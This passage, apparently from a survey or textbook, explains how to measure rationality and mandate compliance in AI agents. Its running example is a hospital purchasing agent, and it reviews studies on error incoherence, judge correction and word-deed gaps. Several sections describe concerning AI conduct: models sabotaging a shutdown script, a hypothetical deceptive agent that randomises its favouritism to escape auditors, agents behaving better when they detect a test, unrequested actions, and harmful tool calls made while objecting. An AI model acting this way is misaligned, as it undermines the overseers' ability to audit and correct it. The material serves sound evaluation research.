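- **Implicit red line:** it signs a three-year contract to get a lower price, without asking anyone.

An auditor can check the explicit prohibition against the text of the mandate, but the implicit red line depends on what a reasonable professional would confirm before acting, and reasonable professionals may disagree about that.

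Whether an agent stays within its mandate can depend heavily on whether the prompt states the limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers removed the statement of authorised scope from the prompt given to the coding agent Claude Code. Its rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent had been responding to the sentence about scope rather than working out the limits from the task. However, some of the extra actions may have been reasonable guesses about what the user wanted, since the prompt no longer ruled them out.

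Goals can also be vague. Some models that Menon and colleagues tested said they were following the assigned goal but kept money in the wrong stocks. When the prompt stated explicitly that the agent had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, GPT-5 mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistently perfect, so its earlier score partly reflected the vague prompt.

An auditor can deal with a vague mandate by listing its reasonable readings in advance. Suppose another company has taken over Birch, but the approved list still has the old name. The new owner is approved on one reading but not on another. An action is within the mandate if every reading permits it, and a breach if every reading forbids it. The readings disagree about an order placed with Birch's new owner, so the auditor should count it separately. The auditor might still fault the agent for not asking the manager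 if she was available and there was plenty of time before Friday.

A contradictory mandate may leave the agent with no permitted action. If the manager insists on masks by Friday from an approved supplier, and no approved supplier can deliver before Monday, every order breaks one of her conditions, and so does ordering nothing. If every option counts as a breach, the count does not measure how well the agent behaves. The sensible solution is to treat reporting the conflict as a permitted action in every mandate, and to judge the agent by whether it reports the conflict.

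Contradictory instructions can also come from different people. Menon and colleagues gave the agent the goal of maximising profit in the system prompt, then immediately instructed it in a user message to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Following the user is a failure if the deployer has made clear that the system prompt takes priority. If nobody has set a priority, the deployer's mandate is badly written, and the agent's choice shows only whom it tends to obey.

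## Random error and consistent error

Two agents can have the same error rate even if one errs consistently and the other errs at random. Suppose a hospital gives two purchasing agents the same 100 orders, and each gets 20 wrong. The first agent misreads any quote that prices masks by the box, and 20 of the orders involve such a quote. The second has a 20% chance of making a slip on any order. If the hospital repeats the exercise, the first agent will fail on the same 20 orders. The second will again fail on about 20, but on average only four of them will be orders it got wrong the first time.

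The two agents need different remedies. The hospital could have the second agent draft each order three times and go with the majority. If the slips are independent, an order would then fail only when at least two drafts are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104.$$

This would nearly halve the second agent's failures but do nothing for the first, which needs to learn how to read box prices.

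### Bias and variance

Let $y$ be 1 if an agent gets an order right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let $\bar{y}$ be its average over many attempts at the same order. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(1-y)^2] = \underbrace{(1-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar{y})^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias is how far the agent's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from that average. On an order with box prices, the first agent always scores 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. On other orders, both are 0. The second agent averages 0.8 on every order, so its squared bias is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. Averaged over all the orders, this gives:

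| Agent | Error | Bias squared | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same fifth of orders | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails any order with probability 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

An agent that fails at random with probability $p$ has a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, so its variance share is $1-p$. This is why the second agent gets 80% and not 100%, even though its failures have no pattern. If the hospital reduced its slips to 1% of orders, its variance share would rise to 99%. A high share therefore means only that an agent's remaining errors are erratic, not that the agent is erratic overall.

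### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that people who fear a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal tend to assume that it would pursue that goal with great consistency. Humans, however, are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour, and more intelligent machines might be too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested this idea on language models. They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

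$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)},$$

where the sums run over a set of questions $q_i$. A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a value of 1 means that no error is. They later renamed it "error-incoherence", partly because readers had taken the original word in its everyday sense.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in summer 2025, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software tasks, they applied the squared-error formula above to each test the code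 had to pass. For multiple choice, they mainly used a related formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities.

On every task, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions need more reasoning and leave more room for guessing. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. Splitting runs of the software tasks by number of actions gave the same result.

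This doesn't show that reasoning causes the inconsistency, because confusion could both lengthen a model's reasoning and make its answers less predictable. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long reasoning may be more a symptom of confusion than a cause of inconsistency.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini to each science question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, but did not change bias. A purchasing agent could average draft orders, but not orders it has already placed and cannot cancel.

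Other studies have found both kinds of error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that in 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. By contrast, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the values in problem templates and found that failures were concentrated on a few values, on which the models failed repeatedly. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rare failure is random.

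An agent can act consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases in which a model acted consistently on a hard question, and the model was wrong in 52 of them. The error rate is high partly because the paper defined hard questions as those the models, on average, got right less than 40% of the time. On easier questions, consistency mostly went with higher accuracy.

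### Mixed results on model size

Larger models made fewer errors, but whether those errors were more or less consistent depended on the experiment. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, and the rise was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The paper also includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 machines, organisms, people and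 institutions by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but a few people's impressions are weak evidence about how machines fail.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the measure itself can produce the apparent rise with size. Let $\hat{p}_m$ be the share of samples that give the model's most common answer, and $\hat{p}_g$ the share that give the right one. When each sample is a single letter, the logarithmic version of incoherence for one question is approximately

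$$\frac{1-\hat{p}_m}{1-\hat{p}_g}.$$

If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the question scores 1, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues ran invented results through the original code. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1.000, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. An even split among three options, which looks like the least coherent behavior, scored 0.940. As models improve, their most common answer is right on more questions, so their score can rise even if they change their answers less often.

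The same thing happens with squared error, though less starkly. When the hospital reduces its second agent's random slips from 20% to 1%, variance's share of the error rises from 80% to 99%, even though the chance that two attempts at the same order give different results falls from 32% to about 2%.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in three open-weight families. This seriously weakens the evidence that language models become less consistent as they get larger, but it doesn't affect the training experiment.

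The finding about reasoning length holds up better. By the formula above, lower accuracy should tend to lower a model's score, but longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and a higher score, so the models' answers probably did vary more when they reasoned for longer. Mistakes in the answer keys could still explain a little of the trend. Hägele and colleagues assume the keys contain none, but a good model would give the same answer to an easy question every time, and a mistaken key would mark that answer wrong every time.

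### Whether variance shows the lack of a goal

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Measuring how errors vary is not enough to support this claim, because the claim is about goals.

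The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection using a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of the model's error is random, but the post argues that this is no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to ours. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent. The post adds that a consistent error may come from lack of ability, in which case the error tells us little about what a capable system would try to do.

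Sohl-Dickstein conceded in the comments that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, but he defended the paper. On this view, high variance is reassuring because any unintended goal would change from one run to the next and over time. If a deceptive AI consistently worked towards an outcome its developers didn't want, its errors would show up as bias.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued in more detail that an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, because it knows which actions serve that goal. If it picked a new goal at random each day, it would keep undoing its own work. Mostly random errors in a powerful system are therefore some evidence that it is not a competent agent with a fixed bad goal.

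The argument has some force, but an agent may have good reason to vary its behaviour. Suppose a purchasing agent secretly wants to favour Birch and sends it one in five of the orders that should go elsewhere, chosen at random so that auditors don't notice a pattern. Its variance share is 80%, the same as that of the agent that makes innocent slips. An agent could also behave well whenever it suspects a test. The post's author similarly replies that deceptive agents could look incoherent but friendly while being measured.

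The measure also requires a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. A high variance share is good evidence that an agent's failures on the tested tasks are not all one repeated mistake, but much weaker evidence about the agent's goals.

### Asking the same question 20 times

An agent can also vary its answers without making any error. Graham and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In one, the question is ambiguous and different runs interpret it differently. Their example is an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Other researchers found that the models largely stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task.

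The other cause is indifference, since something trivial may decide between two options that an agent values equally. Mazeika and colleagues, whose claims about coherent values Ajayi and colleagues challenged, made models choose which country's citizens to save. When another team added a neutral option to such choices, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. It may have given its earlier answers only because it was forced to choose, without preferring either option.

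To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either were high-stakes or had a clear answer. One question was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another was whether you may keep the cash from a lost wallet if you return the rest. A model could reason first and give any response, so one that always declined to answer would count as consistent.

They asked each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is

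$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

$H$ is 0 when all 20 answers agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5, had an average spread of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. So the models rarely gave incompatible answers, but every model gave some.

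Narrowly finetuned models did much worse. These were versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on one kind of material, such as code with undisclosed security holes. Researchers use such models to study what an AI with bad goals might be like. The one trained on insecure code had a spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When repeatedly asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. A model trained on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?", which looks more like a tendency to bring up Hitler than a stable character.

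Researchers usually assess such models by how often they give bad answers. Like counting the purchasing agents' failures, this can't distinguish a model with a steady bad goal from one that switches between characters. Some of the contradictions may also come from lost ability. The insecure-code model's score on a mathematics test fell from 94% to 78%, though several other finetuned models gave contradictory answers without any such loss. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in a small number of trials.

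For 92% of the sets, a second, smaller judge agreed with the first about whether the answers contained more than one position. The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions they thought had clear answers tend to be ones that developers already train models to handle, which could favour the frontier models. The test also doesn't detect mistakes, so a model that gave the same terrible advice 20 times would get a perfect score.

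### How both results can hold

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures what share of a model's errors is random. The resampling study measures how often a model contradicts itself, whether or not its answers are wrong. The purchasing agent in the earlier example slips at random on 1% of orders, so variance accounts for 99% of its squared error. Yet 20 attempts at one order would all succeed about 82% of the time. The first study could therefore correctly describe the agent's errors as almost entirely incoherent, while the second could correctly report that the agent rarely contradicts itself.

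The conditions differed too. Hägele and colleagues found the most variation on hard questions and long tasks. Graham and colleagues asked short questions with clear answers, and their models had no tools and used little or no built-in reasoning. A model could well give consistent answers about drink-driving but behave erratically forty steps into debugging software. Neither study shows how often a purchasing agent would contradict itself during a long negotiation with a supplier.

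Graham and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the claim that consistency gets worse as models grow. But their results and that claim can both be correct for the same data, because one describes the make-up of the errors and the other describes how often the answers change. How often the answers change is more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a larger model will be more predictable.

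### Which errors are irrational

Neither kind of error is irrational in itself. A consistent error may be the rational pursuit of another goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. Suppose a developer rewarded the purchasing agent for speed, but the hospital wanted low prices. If the agent always orders from the first supplier to reply, its error by the hospital's standard is pure bias, but it may be serving its operative goal perfectly. A consistent error can also come from a false belief or an inability to read box prices.

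Consistency can strengthen a charge of irrationality. If the agent writes that Birch is better but orders from Cedar every time the two quote the same price, each order conflicts with its stated judgement. The conflict is still real when it is predictable, provided the auditor has good evidence that the agent's statements reflect its actual judgement.

Variation may likewise be harmless. If Birch and Cedar offer the same masks at the same price and delivery date, an agent that orders from Birch on Monday and Cedar on Tuesday loses nothing. A rational mixed strategy, such as counting a random crate, is also harmless, since standard theory treats every move it might produce as rational, as Gibbard explains in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. A commenter on the LessWrong post worries that the Hot Mess measure would therefore classify a perfect game player as incoherent. That would happen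 if an auditor marked only one move as correct, but not necessarily if the auditor scored the result, since two different orders that both satisfy the manager add no error or variance.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents working through software tools mostly chose the same tools in the same order across repeated runs, but varied more in the details they entered. Agents that kept to the same sequence of tools succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those that didn't. Varying the details had no statistically significant relation to success. A purchasing agent can probably word its emails differently each time without harm, but it is a problem if the agent sometimes skips the check on approved suppliers.

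The small discount that reveals indifference can also help an auditor tell harmless variation from harmful variation. If the purchasing agent keeps alternating between Birch and Cedar after Birch takes ten dollars off, it overpays by an average of five dollars an order, which conflicts with its purpose. The auditor could also reword the manager's instruction. If the agent then makes the same choice every time, its earlier variation probably came from an ambiguous instruction, which the manager is better placed to fix than the agent.

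## Turning the definition into a frequency

An auditor who has found one irrational order usually wants to know how often the agent places them. The irrationality rate answers this for one standard at a time:

$$\text{irrationality rate} = \frac{\text{violations of the standard}}{\text{opportunities to violate it}}.$$

Suppose the auditor records 1,000 actions by the hospital's purchasing agent. Most of them load web pages or read emails. In 200 of them, the agent chose a supplier after recording in its log which one it judged better, so it had an opportunity to act against its own judgement. A judge, either a person or another model, flags 12 of these choices as violations. That is 1.2% of all actions but 6% of opportunities. If the agent had loaded another 1,000 web pages and placed the same orders, the first rate would have fallen to 0.6% and the second would have stayed at 6%.

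### Units, opportunities and violations

After writing down the standard and before collecting any data, the auditor has to choose a unit. One mask order might involve 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes), 12 tool calls, two decisions and one task. If the agent gets one of the two decisions wrong, its error rate is 0.02%, 8%, 50% or 100%, depending on the unit.

Tokens are a poor unit, because a wordy agent would look more rational than a terse one. Tool calls work well for a limit such as not opening patient records, since any call could break it. Decisions are the natural unit for conflicts with beliefs or goals. For an axiom, the unit is a set of choices, so comparing three suppliers in pairs gives one opportunity to violate transitivity, not three. The manager may care most about whole tasks. If each decision has a 6% chance of a violation, a task with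 ten independent decisions has a 46% chance of at least one.

An opportunity is a decision at which the agent could have violated the standard and the auditor could have detected the violation. If only one approved supplier has masks, the agent can't pick the wrong approved supplier, but it can still buy from an unapproved one. The denominator, which is the number of opportunities, therefore has to be counted separately for each standard.

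Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, apply this idea to beliefs. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that accepted the first two claims but denied the third counted as incoherent. If a model rejected either of the first two, the researchers excluded the case, because denying the third is then consistent. Similarly, if a purchasing agent never names the better supplier in its log, the auditor cannot catch it acting against that log.

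The rule for a violation should be precise enough that two people who apply it separately nearly always agree. For conflicts with the agent's beliefs, it might require that the log shows that the agent judged one supplier better, then ordered from another without receiving new information in between, and that the order loses at least five dollars by the agent's own figures. The five-dollar minimum excludes small conflicts that could come from noise in the agent's reported probabilities. The rule also needs a verdict of "undecided" for records that don't settle the question.

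### Choosing which runs to sample

A rate describes an agent on a particular collection of tasks. The auditor could draw past orders at random from the hospital's records and have the agent handle each one several times. Repeats are easy to run, but they only reduce the uncertainty that comes from the agent's own randomness, not the uncertainty that comes from which orders were drawn.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, the auditor will usually learn more from new orders. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output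 is, to get steadier results. A purchasing agent at a lower temperature may behave differently from the one the hospital uses.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Some of the 12 flags may be false alarms, and the judge may have missed other violations. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent decisions that it leaves alone. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.98. If the true rate is $r$, the share of opportunities that the judge flags should be

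$$f = 0.90\,r + 0.02\,(1-r).$$

Solving for $r$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to the failure rates of language models:

$$r = \frac{f - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = \frac{0.06-0.02}{0.88} \approx 0.045.$$

On these figures, about nine of the 200 choices were real violations. The judge flagged eight of them, along with about four choices that were not violations. If it had screened all 1,000 actions, it would have falsely flagged about 16 more, which is another reason to look only at opportunities.

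The 4.5% still needs an interval. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing intervals, researchers have largely reported evaluation results without them. The 4.5% is uncertain because it comes from only 200 opportunities and because the judge's error rates have to be estimated by comparing its verdicts with human ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for both. The last two rows of this table use it, and every row assumes that the opportunities are independent.

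| How much the auditor knows about the judge | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that it makes no mistakes | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Knows its error rates exactly | 4.5% | 1.7% to 9.3% |
| Estimated them from 100 violations and 100 innocent decisions | 4.5% | 0% to 9.8% |
| Estimated them from 100 violations and 1,000 innocent decisions | 4.5% | 1.4% to 9.6% |

With only 100 innocent decisions, the auditor can't rule out that the agent never violated the standard. Most purchasing decisions are innocent, so a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be only 1.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. When violations are rare, that will often mean checking more innocent decisions.

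*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a poor judge makes the correction unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80, the correction divides by 0.4, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by 2.5.

### When the judge finds no violations

Suppose instead that a perfect judge finds no violations in 200 independent opportunities. The true rate could still be above zero. An agent with a rate of $r$ gets through all 200 without a violation with probability $(1-r)^{200}$, which falls to 5% when

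$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound by dividing three by the number of opportunities.

The usual textbook interval would hide this. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the standard error of a sample with no violations is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which the first row of the table uses, or a Bayesian one.

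A rate well below 1.5% can still matter to a large buyer. If the agent violates the standard once in 1,000 opportunities, a test with 200 opportunities will find no violations 82% of the time, but the agent will commit about 100 violations in 100,000 decisions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and extrapolating from the highest estimates. It reports forecasts that held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The auditor could likewise look for the kinds of order that the purchasing agent is most likely to get wrong.

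### Decisions in the same run

The calculations above assume independent opportunities, but decisions within one run usually aren't independent. If the agent misreads the price list at the start, it may carry the mistake through every later order. It may also copy its own earlier behavior, which Arike and colleagues suspected agents were doing when they drifted from their goals.

Suppose the 200 opportunities come from 20 runs of ten, and the 12 flagged violations all come from two runs, with six in each. The auditor has really seen two bad runs out of 20. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each run before squaring them. If $v_{i,c}$ is 1 when decision $i$ in run $c$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, $\bar v$ is the average, and $n$ is the number of opportunities, then to a close approximation

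$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (v_{i,c} - \bar v)\Big)^2}.$$

This comes to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the auditor ignores the grouping into runs. The 200 opportunities provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. In real tests, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on another test.

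The rule of three needs the same caution. If a run is either entirely clean or entirely bad, 20 clean runs show only that fewer than about 14% of runs are bad, however many decisions each run contains. The clustered formula doesn't help here because it also gives zero when there are no violations. Bowyer and colleagues found the formula unreliable with few clusters, and prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

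An auditor can use resampling to account for clustering while correcting for the judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of peer reviews. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew whole papers at random, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the corrected rates formed the interval. For the purchasing agent, the auditor would draw whole runs instead of papers.

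### Language models as judges

Reading 200 decisions in full is slow, so the hospital may want to use a language model as the judge, but such a judge can miss many problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a company's customers. In one batch, the automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but the reviewers found 23 defects in them.

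The judge had recorded many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent handled confirmations. But the scoring form had categories only for intent, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The check that could block the agent didn't use these scores. The authors work for the company that runs the agent. They studied only one system, so other judges may do much better.

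The judge was also worse at detecting faults that showed up only across several messages, such as an order that no longer matched what the customer had agreed to. This is a serious weakness for measuring irrationality, because finding an action that goes against a belief always requires comparing two events. A judge given only the order from Cedar can't detect that it conflicts with the earlier recommendation of Birch in the log. The auditor should therefore give the judge the whole run and a form with a category for each standard.

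Zhang and colleagues note that the correction for judge errors breaks down when the judge flags nothing, since there is no signal to correct. An auditor may be able to spot this problem, because a judge with a specificity of 0.98 should raise about four false alarms in 200 sound decisions and has less than a 2% chance of raising none. If such a judge flags nothing, it is more likely that the judge isn't working as expected than that the agent is flawless.

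The judge's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose a new purchasing agent explains its bad orders more persuasively, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If the judge still flags 6% of opportunities, the old correction gives a rate of 4.5%, but the true rate is 6.9%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reusing a calibration this way assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model. A new sample of human verdicts for each new agent would test that assumption.

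### What a count hides

Suppose two agents each have 200 opportunities. One commits ten violations that cost the hospital $1 each, and the other commits one violation that costs $50. The first agent's irrationality rate is 5%, ten times the second's. But the first agent's mean regret, the average value lost per opportunity, is 5 cents, and the second's is 25 cents.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm the breaches do, then multiplies the two to get a risk score. A breach has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If a 1-dollar loss counts as low severity (0.25) and a 50-dollar loss as high (1), the first agent's risk is $0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$ and the second's is $0.005 \times 1 = 0.005$. The first agent gets the worse score, although it cost the hospital a fifth as much, because a 50-dollar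 loss counts as only four times as bad as a 1-dollar loss. Severity bands are useful when nobody can put a price on the harm, but they can reverse a ranking based on known dollar losses.

Mean regret is the better measure when the losses are in the same units and the hospital wants to know how much the agent's mistakes cost. It is less precise when a few large losses make up most of the total. The second agent's mean regret of 25 cents has a standard error of about 25 cents because it comes from one event.

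A count of violations is better than mean regret when a violation has no natural dollar value. An unapproved order can save the hospital money, so mean regret might reward the agent for breaking the rule. An agent with circular preferences may not have lost any money yet. A count also helps an engineer find a recurring fault, since ten 1-dollar mistakes with the same cause show a pattern that one large mistake does not. The auditor can publish both figures along with the largest single loss. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

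### Turning word and deed into rates

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced ICBench, a benchmark that scores several kinds of inconsistency, in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*. One part compares a model's opinion on a matter with the action it says, in another prompt, that it would take.

Answers can differ simply because the model is random, so Yang and colleagues subtract ordinary variation. Let $d$ be the chance that an answer about opinion disagrees with an answer about action, and $d_0$ the chance that two answers about opinion disagree with each other. For a single question where $d$ is at least $d_0$, the score is

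$$\frac{d - d_0}{1 - d_0}.$$

Suppose the purchasing agent names Birch 90% of the time when the auditor asks which supplier is better, but only 50% of the time when the auditor asks which one it would order from. Then $d = 0.5$ and $d_0 = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so the score is 0.39. The eight open-weight models that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 0.31 and 0.41. Larger models did not reliably score better on this part, though they mostly did on mathematics.

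This score differs from the share of decisions that conflict with an opinion, and it also depends on which answers the researchers treat as the starting point. If the purchasing agent's opinions were evenly split but its choices favoured Birch nine times in ten, $d$ and $d_0$ would both be 0.5 and the score would be zero. The "deed" is also only a written answer about what the model would do.

Not every inconsistency in ICBench is irrational, either. Another part adds a hint to a mathematics problem, such as a claim that most students chose A, and counts any change in the model's answer as an inconsistency. But an unsure model may have good reason to take the hint seriously. A third part checks whether a model's explanation matches its reasoning, but only for answers already marked inconsistent in the other parts. Two of the smallest models gave a final answer that differed from the one in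 their reasoning in over 30% of those cases, but this rate is not an estimate for their answers in general.

Later benchmarks use tool calls as the deeds. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. Varying the language, the social pressure and the system prompt produced 194,400 trials. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it carried out a harmful action while also refusing or objecting.

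The denominator here is 16,822 substantive calls. As a share of all completed trials, the figure would be about 0.7%. The choice of denominator also affects how models compare. Llama 4 Scout had a gap in 50% of its substantive calls and Qwen3-14B in 4%. But Llama made only 272 such calls and Qwen made 3,036, so over the same number of trials they had similar numbers of gaps, 137 and about 124. Llama rarely acted on a harmful request, but when it did, it often objected as well. Three models made no substantive calls, so their rate is undefined, not zero.

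The 8.57% is also uncertain because the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, makes mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 83 of the Portuguese cases by hand and confirmed only two thirds of those the judge had called gaps. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. Two other language models gave similar rates to o4-mini on a shared sample, but all three could be making the same mistakes. The judge also saw only the tested model's final text and tool calls, so it may have counted cases where the model acted first and objected afterwards, rather than acting against a judgement it had already made.

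In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a workplace decision, and then pushed back against its choice. They counted a gap if the agent had promised to comply but its final choice broke the policy. All three models they tested claimed full compliance, yet they broke the policy at different rates. When every agent promises to comply, the gap rate is the same as the rate of policy violations, and the promise adds no information. The study's 5,760 runs come from only 12 scenarios, so its intervals need to allow for clustering by scenario.

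### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave better when it can tell that somebody is testing it. Suppose the purchasing agent violates the standard at 0.5% of opportunities when it recognises a test and at 6% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the auditor will measure

$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 1.6\%,$$

while the rate in ordinary use is 6%. More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

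ICBench comes close to testing this, since it compares a model's answers in "development" and "deployment". But the development prompt also tells the model that it is free from moderation and may bypass standard filters, so a model that answers differently may just be following those instructions. The wording of a test can change behavior a great deal even if no model suspects it is being tested. Bonás and colleagues found harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when the system prompt told models to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.64% when it didn't.

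The hospital can reduce the problem by building tests from real orders, with the agent's usual system prompt and tools. It can also have people check a random sample of the agent's live orders. If the live rate is clearly higher than the test rate on similar orders, the test rate is a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

### Vague goals and other ways to lower the rate

Once a rate becomes a target, a company that sells purchasing agents has a reason to make violations harder to prove. The easiest way may be to state a vaguer goal. Suppose the company replaces "lowest cost" with "good value", and eight of 12 confirmed violations become undecided. If the auditor drops those cases, the rate falls from 12 out of 200 (6%) to four out of 192 (about 2%), even though the agent placed the same orders.

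The vendor could also train the agent to stop naming the better supplier in its log, which would remove the opportunities to catch it acting against its judgement. Or the vendor could add hundreds of easy decisions to the test, such as choosing between identical masks at $5 and $50. An agent could get a rate of zero by never ordering anything.

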